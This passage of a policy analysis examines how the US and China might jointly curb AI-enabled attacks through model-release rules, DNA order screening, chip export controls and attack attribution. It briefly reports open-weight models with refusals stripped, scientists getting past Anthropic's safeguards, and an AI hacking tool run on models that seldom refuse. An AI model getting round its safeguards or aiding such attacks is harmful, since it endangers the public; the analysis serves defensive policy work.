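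The most detailed Chinese example of limits on only the most dangerous models is the set of rules DeepSeek published on 3 December. The company will compare each new model with existing ones separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek can publish a model weaker than the best open one, but a model that equals or beats the best open one needs further analysis and approval. The company will not publish the weights of a model at the world's frontier without documented evidence of a safety margin. It will test candidates without the filters its own service uses. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that permission to offer a model online does not include permission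 to publish it.

The policy measures a release by what it would add to what misusers can already get, as in the game with a third country. That is sensible for one company, but the limit on what can be released rises whenever a less careful developer publishes something stronger. DeepSeek also judges its own safety margin, and its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, according to Actualno.

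If Washington and Beijing each made a rule of this kind binding on their own companies, and government testers replaced the companies' own, the rules would cover nearly all the models that currently matter. A company that could no longer publish its best model could still sell access to it, so it would gain little from being the only one to release. The rule would delay terrorists and criminals until some other country's open models caught up. It would do less to hinder third states, which can train their own models on a hosted model's answers or steal its weights.

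## Could controls on DNA orders do what controls on AI cannot?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and strips out its refusals can get instructions and designs from it, but to make a pathogen they also need laboratory equipment, living cells and the pathogen's genetic material. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that in August 2026 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute published a study in which AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which infect bacteria. Someone had to make the DNA and test it to find out whether the designs worked.

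Few laboratories make long pieces of DNA themselves. A scientist sends a sequence to a supplier, which builds the molecule from chemicals and ships it within days. The supplier can check the order whatever AI model the customer used, if any. For a joint policy, this is a large advantage over rules on models, because the check still works after a developer has published a model's weights or a user has got past the safeguards on a hosted model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got past the safeguards on its models, though the company did not claim that they meant harm.

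### Checking the order and the customer

A DNA supplier screens an order by comparing the requested sequence with lists of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. If something matches, its staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. They keep records and tell the police about orders they cannot explain.

A DNA order that matches part of a dangerous virus is usually innocent, since vaccine researchers need such parts too. Suppliers therefore find it harder to judge whether a customer is legitimate than to check the sequence, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

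Companies were the first to screen DNA orders. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that private firms started to develop screening software after scientists built poliovirus from chemicals in 2002. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). In 2009 five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol.

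Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) puts the members' share of the world market at about 80%, and infers that roughly one order in five goes unscreened. That is a rough guess, because market share measures sales, not orders. It is also a poor guide to how hard it would be to find a supplier that doesn't screen, since an attacker needs only one, and a tiny company would do as well as a large one. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts companies instead, and sets a goal that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers by 2030.

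Cost is the main reason that some companies do not screen orders. Jason Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, while a competitor that skips it may win the sale. Yassif adds that screening becomes a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper, because each check costs about the same as before. ChinaTalk counters that the largest firms would not have volunteered if screening were a serious drag on business, and that AI could make customer checks cheaper. But large firms can spread the cost over far more orders, so their willingness proves little about the small firms that matter most here.

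### How often it works

Software that screens DNA orders has done well in published tests. In October 2025, a study in *Science* reported a gap in the software that suppliers use, and the developers released fixes before the paper came out. The patched tools flagged, on average, about 97% of the test sequences that most concerned the researchers.

Suppliers did far worse in a test with real orders. Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that, in an FBI-approved experiment, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material they should have stopped.

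The software study measured whether a program recognised a sequence. Esvelt's test also depended on whether the supplier ran such a program and what its staff did with a warning. Esvelt's result is closer to what an attacker would encounter, although suppliers may have improved since. IFP wants 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, compared with about 5% in Esvelt's test.

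### What the law requires

| | Main text | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of 5 November 2026 | A condition of federal research money; full force in October 2027 |
| China | Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021 | Binding, but with no explicit duty to screen orders |
| European Union | European Commission proposal of December 2025 | None until the Parliament and member governments adopt it |
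| Britain | Government guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary |

The US health department first published screening guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023, but both versions only made recommendations. President Biden's executive order on AI led the White House science office (OSTP) to release its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. Under the framework, scientists with federal money for life sciences research could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. This requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

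On 5 May 2025, nine days after that date, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

The new policy is much tougher. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and run mock attacks on suppliers, which until now have mostly certified their own compliance. Suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A scientist who buys from a supplier that doesn't follow these rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

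The rule also covers desktop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make DNA without a supplier. New machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. But the rule does not apply to machines already in use, and it only encourages manufacturers to buy them back, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford, quoted in the summary, called the policy real progress but was not sure that NIST would get the money to carry it out.

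Private companies and individuals without federal money can still buy DNA from any supplier. The people most likely to attempt an attack with AI's help are probably in this group. A rule that makes most big suppliers screen orders may still protect against them, if those suppliers find it simpler to screen every customer. A future president could also change the policy without Congress.

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in a letter calling for mandatory screening of DNA orders, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in a rule that other companies would pay for, but the DNA manufacturers were asking for a rule on themselves. A Senate bill that Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require suppliers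 to screen orders, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants lawmakers to merge it with a House bill and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

China has no mandatory national screening rule, according to ChinaTalk, though some sections of its Biosecurity Law could plausibly support one. The European proposal is part of a larger biotechnology bill that ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, calls "must-pass". If the EU adopts it before Congress acts, the first screening law to cover an entire large market may come from Europe rather than from the United States or China.

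### What Chinese and American scientists have already done

BGI and GenScript, two of the biggest suppliers with Chinese roots, belong to the industry consortium, which BGI joined in 2017. They therefore already promise to follow the same protocol as their American competitors, and they kept doing so while their governments were cutting back on sharing virus samples and disease experts.

A second body, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), grew out of work by NTI and the World Economic Forum to create the Common Mechanism, a free screening tool for suppliers that could not afford their own. IBBIS, a non-profit that opened in Geneva in 2024, now maintains the tool. Chinese companies and experts have worked with IBBIS, which is fairly safe for them because it belongs to neither government.

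The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 are meant for scientists rather than DNA suppliers. Scholars at Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security drafted them with a worldwide network of science academies. The ten principles include obeying the law, managing research risks, training students and taking care over what to publish. Universities can adapt them into their own codes of conduct but are not required to.

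China had long wanted such a code under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons but has no inspectors. The treaty's members did not endorse the guidelines at their 2022 review conference. The drafting still showed that Chinese and American experts can agree on a text about biological misuse when relations between their governments are bad, but it did not test whether either government would impose rules on companies.

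### A joint requirement

If the United States and China each required every DNA supplier on their territory to screen all orders and customers, the two laws would cover a large part of the trade that an American law alone would miss. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk.

The two countries' interests overlap unusually well here, because an engineered disease would threaten both and a law against careless DNA suppliers would not slow either side's AI. The law should not slow biotechnology much either, since ordering DNA takes days and developing a drug takes years. The old dispute over who counts as a terrorist need not arise, because the list would name DNA sequences rather than groups. Customer checks could revive that dispute if the governments exchanged names, but each could run its own checks without sharing names.

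Trouble is more likely to come from companies and trade. Washington has treated BGI as a security threat, putting it on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies in 2022, while the industry treats it as a partner in screening. American advocates also present screening as good for business at home. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that suppliers who refuse to comply would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. If the United States certified suppliers but left out Chinese ones that met the standard, Beijing would have reason to see certification as another trade barrier.

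DNA is much easier to control than a model's weights because it is a physical product that customers pay for and that fairly few companies make in quantity. ChinaTalk adds that China already runs identity checks on most of its population, which would make verifying customers easier. That helps with buyers inside China, but a Chinese supplier would find a new customer in a third country as hard to check as an American supplier would.

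Compliance with controls on DNA orders is easier to check than compliance with most promises about AI. The two governments could agree on a set of test orders, have independent testers place them in both countries, and compare how many each country's suppliers stopped. Neither would need to see the other's models or intelligence. They would have to keep the detailed results secret, though, because attackers could use a published list of suppliers that failed to choose where to order. Keeping attackers unsure which suppliers would fail is one of IFP's goals. The governments could exchange only the overall share of test orders stopped, a limit like the one on plutonium readings at Semipalatinsk.

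The requirement could also survive a quarrel, as China's ban on fentanyl variants did, because each country would be enforcing its own law. ChinaTalk calls this demonstrated cooperation, in which each country does something it wants to do anyway and lets the other see the evidence. The joint tests would be less likely to survive a quarrel.

### Whom it would miss

Screening would hinder a lone attacker or a small group much more than a government. A third state can buy its own synthesis machines, train its own chemists, or tell a local company to fill an order and keep quiet. It may not need synthetic DNA at all. The Soviet Union and Iraq built biological weapons from natural strains before anyone could order a gene online. Aum Shinrikyo also used natural bacteria, so screening would not have stopped that group either. Screening can make the newer route, building an organism from its genetic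 sequence, harder for people who have no other way to get the organism. AI is most likely to help with that route, which starts with information.

The fentanyl ban is a model for controls on DNA orders, but sellers got round it through Mexico, and DNA buyers could likewise turn to suppliers in countries without a rule. Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that access to the American market could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would adopt it to keep selling there. If China set the same condition, few large suppliers could refuse it, but small ones that sell only at home or to neighbouring countries could. The two powers would do better to offer these small companies free software and help rather than threaten to cut off sales, since they have no American or Chinese customers to lose. IBBIS already maintains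 a free tool, and the Hindustan Times article suggests that India could sell affordable maintenance of screening systems to laboratories across the developing world.

Desktop synthesizers are the harder problem in the long run. ChinaTalk notes that they are "not yet magic pathogen printers", and the new American rule deals sensibly with new ones. But a manufacturer in any other country could sell a machine that makes DNA without anyone's authorization, and once a laboratory has one, no supplier sees the orders. The two governments would need to cover the makers of these machines in the same law as the DNA suppliers while the machines are still limited, because neither government can recall those already sold.

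## Can AI chip controls be aimed at third states and armed groups but not at China?

AI chips, like made-to-order DNA, are physical products that buyers have to get from a supplier, but far fewer companies can make them. TSMC makes most of the leading chips to American designs, so the United States has a large say in who gets them. Since 2022 Washington has used that power mainly against China, the partner it would need in any joint effort to keep chips from terrorists and third states.

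### From one country to forty-three

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly the number of calculations a chip can do per second, weighted by their precision. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, has a TPP of almost 16,000. Anyone, including a foreign reseller, needs a licence to send chips above a certain rating to a restricted country or company. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

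BIS aimed the first controls, in October 2022, at China. Chinese buyers began getting the chips through other countries, and a year later BIS widened the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The additions included Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended chip export licensing to almost the whole world. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely; most other countries, including Israel, Poland and India, faced a cap; and China and countries under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused. Exporters would also have needed a licence to send the weights of the most capable closed models abroad. This was the closest the United States has come to a general nonproliferation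 rule for AI, because it covered models as well as chips and applied to partners as well as adversaries. Partners and chip companies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

President Trump preferred deals with individual countries. That same month he toured the Gulf and backed a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to each of G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. G42 had earlier promised to phase out Chinese equipment. BIS had restricted the Emirates in 2023, but by July 2026 a rule specific to the country gave it "enhanced favorable treatment".

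The US has also eased its chip controls on China. Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), a chip qualifies for this review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. An exporter may send China and Macau at most half as much of a given chip's processing power as it has shipped to US users. It must also affirm that the chips are not for military use or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.

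### The November rule

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far beyond what their economies would suggest. On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to stop this remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

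The rule requires a licence for any advanced AI chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It also requires a licence anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or from a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. That is the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also applies if a customer elsewhere trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to it.

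The main exemption is for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. They can bring chips into the five countries without a licence as long as the exporter reports the shipments every month, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that American operators get no exemption from the limit on renting to restricted companies. Certain pre-approved companies in the Emirates also need no licence, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

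Data centres that only run recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the rental limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule's introduction seems to require these data centres too to get a licence after 90 days.

BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It listed the five countries because chips might leak from them. Brazil, for example, is not accused of seeking an AI-designed pathogen. The rule mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but as things that a restricted country's military might develop with rented chips. It also repealed the diffusion rule's control on model weights, a month after China's commerce and science ministries had proposed their own licence for exporting the strongest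 models.

Even so, the American rules already treat China more leniently than other embargoed states in one respect. BIS considers lower-performance chips for China case by case, while A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that it presumes refusal for the other embargoed countries. A Chinese company may therefore get H200s that an Iranian or Syrian one almost certainly cannot, which suggests that a rule for third states alone would not be hard to write.

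The legal basis for controlling rented computing is weaker. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services but has not become law. WilmerHale doubts that BIS can impose everything in the rule without that law. A joint rule on renting would have the same problem on the American side.

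### Chips to train a model and chips to run one

How much these controls affect a third state or an armed group depends on how many chips it needs. Suppose a government wants to train a frontier model with 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision normally used for training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40% of that speed. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip does about 3.1 × 10²¹ calculations, so the government needs roughly 160,000 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost almost $5 billion, and they would draw about 200 megawatts before cooling. A government could hardly buy or run so many without being noticed.

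Running a finished model takes far less. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 4 bits, fills 500 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so four of them can hold the model. That leaves about 64 gigabytes for the working memory the model needs to handle text, which is tight. A standard server with eight cards can hold the same model with plenty of room, or barely fit one with 2 trillion parameters, about the size of the largest Chinese open-weight models.

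| Task | Chips needed | Share of the rule's 750-chip rental limit |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days | 160,000 H100s | About 210 times the limit |
| Repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in five months | 750 H100s | The whole limit |
| Run a trillion-parameter model with ample working memory | 8 H200s | About 1% |
| Run the same model with very little working memory | 4 H200s | About 0.5% |

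The government would need more than 50 years to train the frontier model with 750 H100s, but it could train a weaker, still useful model much sooner. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, a strong model for late 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. At that rate, 750 chips would need about five months. V3's weights are public, so the government would do better to download them, or those of a newer model, and use its chips for further training on its own data.

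Chip controls can therefore slow a state that wants its own frontier model and limit how many AI agents it can run at once. They hardly affect a small group that runs one downloaded model. At an assumed $3 per card per hour, renting an eight-card server for a weekend would cost about $1,150. The rental limit would still let a data centre rent more than 90 such servers to a company in an embargoed country, though other American laws, such as sanctions on Iran and North Korea, would often forbid the deal.

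### Smuggled chips

Smuggling cases give some idea of the quantities that get through. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they misled suppliers about where servers would end up. The Vanguard USA reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that US officials have reportedly wanted to blacklist.

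At $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips. That is some 3% of what a frontier training run needs, so a government would have to repeat the scheme about thirty times. A group needs less than a thousandth as many chips to run a model, and a dealer who stole or resold four cards would probably never appear in a court case. Most known smuggled shipments have gone to China because it pays well, but the same dealers could sell to a third state that has the money.

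A chip that could prove its location would make bulk smuggling harder. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require such a feature in advanced chips, and Nvidia has developed software that customers can choose to install. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer.

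A server in Singapore could use this method to tell a chip in Malaysia from one in Shenzhen, over 2,500 kilometres away. A server in Dubai would have more trouble telling a local chip from one in southern Iran, only a few hundred kilometres across the Gulf. The method therefore suits the American campaign against smuggling to China better than it would suit a joint campaign against some third states, unless engineers placed several servers close to the chips and set tighter time limits. It also can't identify who is using a chip, so a data centre in Malaysia could pass every location check while renting its machines to an armed group's front company.

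### Customers of the cloud

Someone has to check the data centre's customers to catch the front company, and the November rule makes chip suppliers responsible. A supplier must get information about a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

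These checks establish where a customer's owners are based, which helps find a Chinese company behind a Singaporean one. But a terrorist with a European passport and a newly registered consultancy would pass. Finding him would take checks like those banks make, including proof of identity, a search of terrorist lists and some attention to unusual payments. Cloud companies could do this for all customers, but it would catch only careless terrorists, and anyone rejected could still buy a few AI chips second-hand.

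One American export condition already makes Chinese companies screen customers from other countries. An exporter seeking to sell H200s to China must describe how the Chinese buyer will keep forbidden users from reaching the chips remotely, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The exporter must also list any intended cloud customers in Belarus, Cuba and other restricted countries. The arrangement is one-sided, because American cloud companies give China no such list, but Chinese buyers who accept it are doing much of what a joint rule would require.

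### A second supplier

China also makes AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. Huawei's output has probably grown since, but Chinese developers still want more chips than they can get. Beijing could hardly spare 160,000 chips for a client state's frontier model, but it could easily supply the few hundred or few thousand that a state would need to run and adapt existing models.

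Washington has tried to keep Huawei's chips from spreading. In May 2025, on the day it abandoned the diffusion rule, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law. Later that month a Malaysian deputy minister announced an AI project built on Ascend chips, and her government quickly distanced itself from the project. The warning applied to buyers everywhere, including friendly ones, so its aim was to hold back a competitor. Huawei would be more likely to find customers in countries where American companies may not sell at all, so a supplier rule without China would send those countries to Huawei, just as a buyer in the 1950s could turn from one reactor supplier to another.

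### What a joint rule would need

The two governments would need a list of countries. BIS now restricts Macau and 24 embargoed countries, including China. Beijing would reject most of that list. It would find UN arms embargoes easier to accept, because it has voted for many of them. North Korea, Libya, Somalia and Yemen are on the American list and also under UN embargoes, though some of those embargoes apply only to armed groups.

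That list would be easy to agree on partly because it would change little. Somalia and Yemen would not build a 200-megawatt data centre anyway. The countries that could afford to train a frontier model, such as Saudi Arabia, South Korea or India, are friends that one or both powers want as customers. North Korea is the one country where a joint rule might make a real difference, since it has skilled hackers and stolen money and could make good use of a few thousand chips. China is better placed than anyone to stop chips from reaching North Korea, though it has seldom pressed its ally hard.

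The rule would have to rate Chinese and American chips on the same scale. Each government would need to tell the other which sales it had refused, so that a rejected buyer could not turn to the other country's suppliers. For rented computing, the limit would have to be far below 750 chips to affect armed groups, and checking every customer who rents eight chips would cost a great deal for little gain. I think a joint rule should leave small rentals to ordinary identity checks and concentrate on bulk sales to states.

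It would also need to exempt American and Chinese companies. The United States could keep its separate controls on China, and American officials would insist on that. But both sets of rules would rely on the same information. A Malaysian data centre's customer list would show whether Iranian or Chinese companies were renting chips. Chinese officials would expect BIS to use the list for both purposes, and BIS would have good reason to do so. An independent auditor could reduce the problem by reporting only customers from the countries on the joint list, if both governments trusted the auditor.

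Washington would gain more than Beijing from joint controls. It already refuses to sell to most of these countries, so it would lose almost no business, and they could no longer buy from China instead. China would give up possible customers, including Russia and Iran if the controls ever covered them. In return it would get recognition as an equal supplier, which it values, and some protection against a client with dangerous capabilities. It would probably also ask for looser controls on its own purchases, and few American politicians could agree to that.

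### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States has started to build a suppliers' group without China. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signers promised to jointly protect the technology and infrastructure behind AI, including against theft and smuggling, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They also called for countries to help enforce one another's rules on sensitive technology, and for five working groups, including one on AI security. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

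The declaration does not name China, but its parts on economic coercion and "non-market policies" repeat standard American complaints about the country. It defines sensitive technologies partly by the harm that could follow if "hostile actors" got them, a phrase that would also fit a terrorist group. Joining did not exempt a country from suspicion, since BIS released its licence rule for Singapore within a day of Singapore's signature.

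*Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, asked about the declaration, said there should be no "drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings". When the United States launched the underlying coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025, it said the aim was not to isolate any country, but Beijing has little reason to believe this. Chinese officials are also suspicious of the chips themselves. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in a chip made for the Chinese market, citing American calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door. A joint rule that relied on location checks would require Beijing to accept a feature it has treated as a spying device, either in all the chips Chinese companies bought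 or at least in those they resold.

Washington and Beijing sometimes suspend export controls on each other. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend the BIS blacklist to affiliates of listed companies. China has suspended export controls on rare earths, lithium-ion batteries and graphite until the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. Either side can end this truce if trade talks fail. If a joint rule on chips for third states became part of the same bargain, North Korea's access to chips could depend on tariff disputes between the two countries.

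## Could rivals agree on who was behind an AI-enabled attack?

Controls on models, DNA orders and chips would all miss some attackers, so sooner or later Washington and Beijing would face an attack that got through. They would then need attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack convincingly enough that others will act. France attempted this in November 2026. The month before, hackers had turned up the temperature in shop refrigerators overnight, spoiling food across the country and starting at least 15 fires. According to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*, French agencies blamed Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and said it had posed as several groups of vigilante hackers. Iran rejected "baseless accusations", according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting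 France* (2026).

Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience at the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, "That was a Chinese model." He offered no public evidence. In *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Yin (2026) interviewed a Chinese professor who called the remark a possible pretext for suppressing Chinese AI. The French had cited the hackers' servers, their methods and traces of Farsi. Those clues could help identify the hackers, but they would not show which AI model, if any, the hackers had used.

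If the United States and China each promised to make their companies refuse dangerous requests, they would have to know which model an attacker had used before they could fix its failure to refuse. They would also have to know who the attacker was, because a terrorist could disguise an attack on one power as the work of the other, and a government could attack through criminals or invented activists and then join in condemning them.

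### Uranium, spores and DNA

Investigators who seize nuclear material can measure its isotopes and impurities, and can use the decay products that have built up in it to estimate when it was last purified. In 1999 Bulgarian customs officers found a few grams of highly enriched uranium in a car. Scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, determined that it came from reprocessed reactor fuel and was last purified in 1993, but they never firmly established which plant had produced it. Identifying the plant requires a sample or record from it for comparison, and governments keep much of this information secret, as Russia did with the plutonium at Semipalatinsk.

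The IAEA also runs a database of lost, stolen and smuggled material. Governments have reported more than 4,000 incidents since 1993, about 350 of them with signs of trafficking or malicious use. The database can help investigators spot a missing source, but only if the government that lost the material has reported the loss.

Biologists who engineer DNA choose which parts to use and how to join them, and software can learn each laboratory's habits. In 2018 Alec Nielsen and Christopher Voigt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a program on tens of thousands of designs that laboratories had deposited with Addgene, a non-profit that distributes them. The program identified the right laboratory 48% of the time. In a 2020 competition covering about 1,300 laboratories, the best entry's first guess was right about 80% of the time, and its top ten guesses included the right laboratory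 about 95% of the time.

Those results are good enough to help narrow a search, but one wrong answer in five is far too many for accusing a government. A secret weapons laboratory would not have deposited its work with Addgene, so the program would either fail to recognise it or point to someone innocent. AI may also make the method less reliable. If a biologist lets a model choose the parts, the design may reflect the model's patterns more than the biologist's.

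The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters shows how long it can take to trace a biological attack, even within one country. The letters killed five people. Their text suggested an Islamist author, and some officials and journalists suspected Iraq. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the same strain and found that the spores matched those in a flask at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, to which many people had access. Officials publicly called one scientist, Steven Hatfill, a "person of interest", and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Another, Bruce Ivins, killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The FBI closed the case in 2010, and a year later a National Academies panel concluded that the science alone could not definitively establish where the spores came from.

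The FBI had police powers over the laboratories, suspects and evidence. An American team investigating a Chinese laboratory, or a Chinese team at Fort Detrick, would have no such powers.

### Clues that hackers leave

Hackers leave traces such as rented servers, reused code and regular working hours. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two tools that a hacking group had built. The group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and its army (Lee 2026, *Dark models*). It had operated since 2018.

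Attackers can forge such traces. Malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea in February 2018, and part of its code seemed to match the work of North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that someone had faked the match. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

The AI tool used in an attack is weaker evidence of who was behind it than it seems. In November 2026 intruders got into a system that the CIA and at least two other American agencies use to analyse public information. They probably used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released in July. Investigators had not identified the intruders, but the apparent use of Artex was one reason for suspecting China, according to Outlook India's *CIA Hacked*. By December officials were blaming China-linked hackers for this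 breach and others at the FBI and the Agriculture Department, though some of the intrusions remained unconfirmed, according to *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) from YAC News, a small outlet.

Anyone could have downloaded Artex, an AI tool that automates cyberattacks. The FBI warned that a variety of hackers were using it, and researchers found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Most of the attackers whose set-ups the FBI examined had connected it to Chinese models, chiefly DeepSeek's, because these were cheap and seldom refused. Criminals outside China would have the same reasons to choose them, so the use of a Chinese model doesn't show that an attacker is Chinese.

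To see how much the quality of a clue matters, suppose Washington thinks there is a 40% chance that a certain Chinese group carried out a break-in, and Beijing thinks 10%. Each then adjusts its estimate by comparing how often the group leaves a given clue with how often other hackers do.

| Clue | Share of the group's break-ins | Share of other hackers' break-ins | Washington's new estimate | Beijing's new estimate |
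|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool anyone can download | 30% | 15% | 57% | 18% |
| A server that almost nobody else uses | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 87% |
| The same server, if others may have hijacked it | 30% | 5% | 80% | 40% |

In the first row, for instance, Washington weighs 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 against 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, and 0.12 is 57% of the total. The two governments come close to agreeing only in the second row, but an intelligence agency often learns about a server like that by secret means, so it can't show Beijing how it knows. Even if it were arguing in good faith, Beijing would end up in the third row if it suspected that someone had planted the clue.

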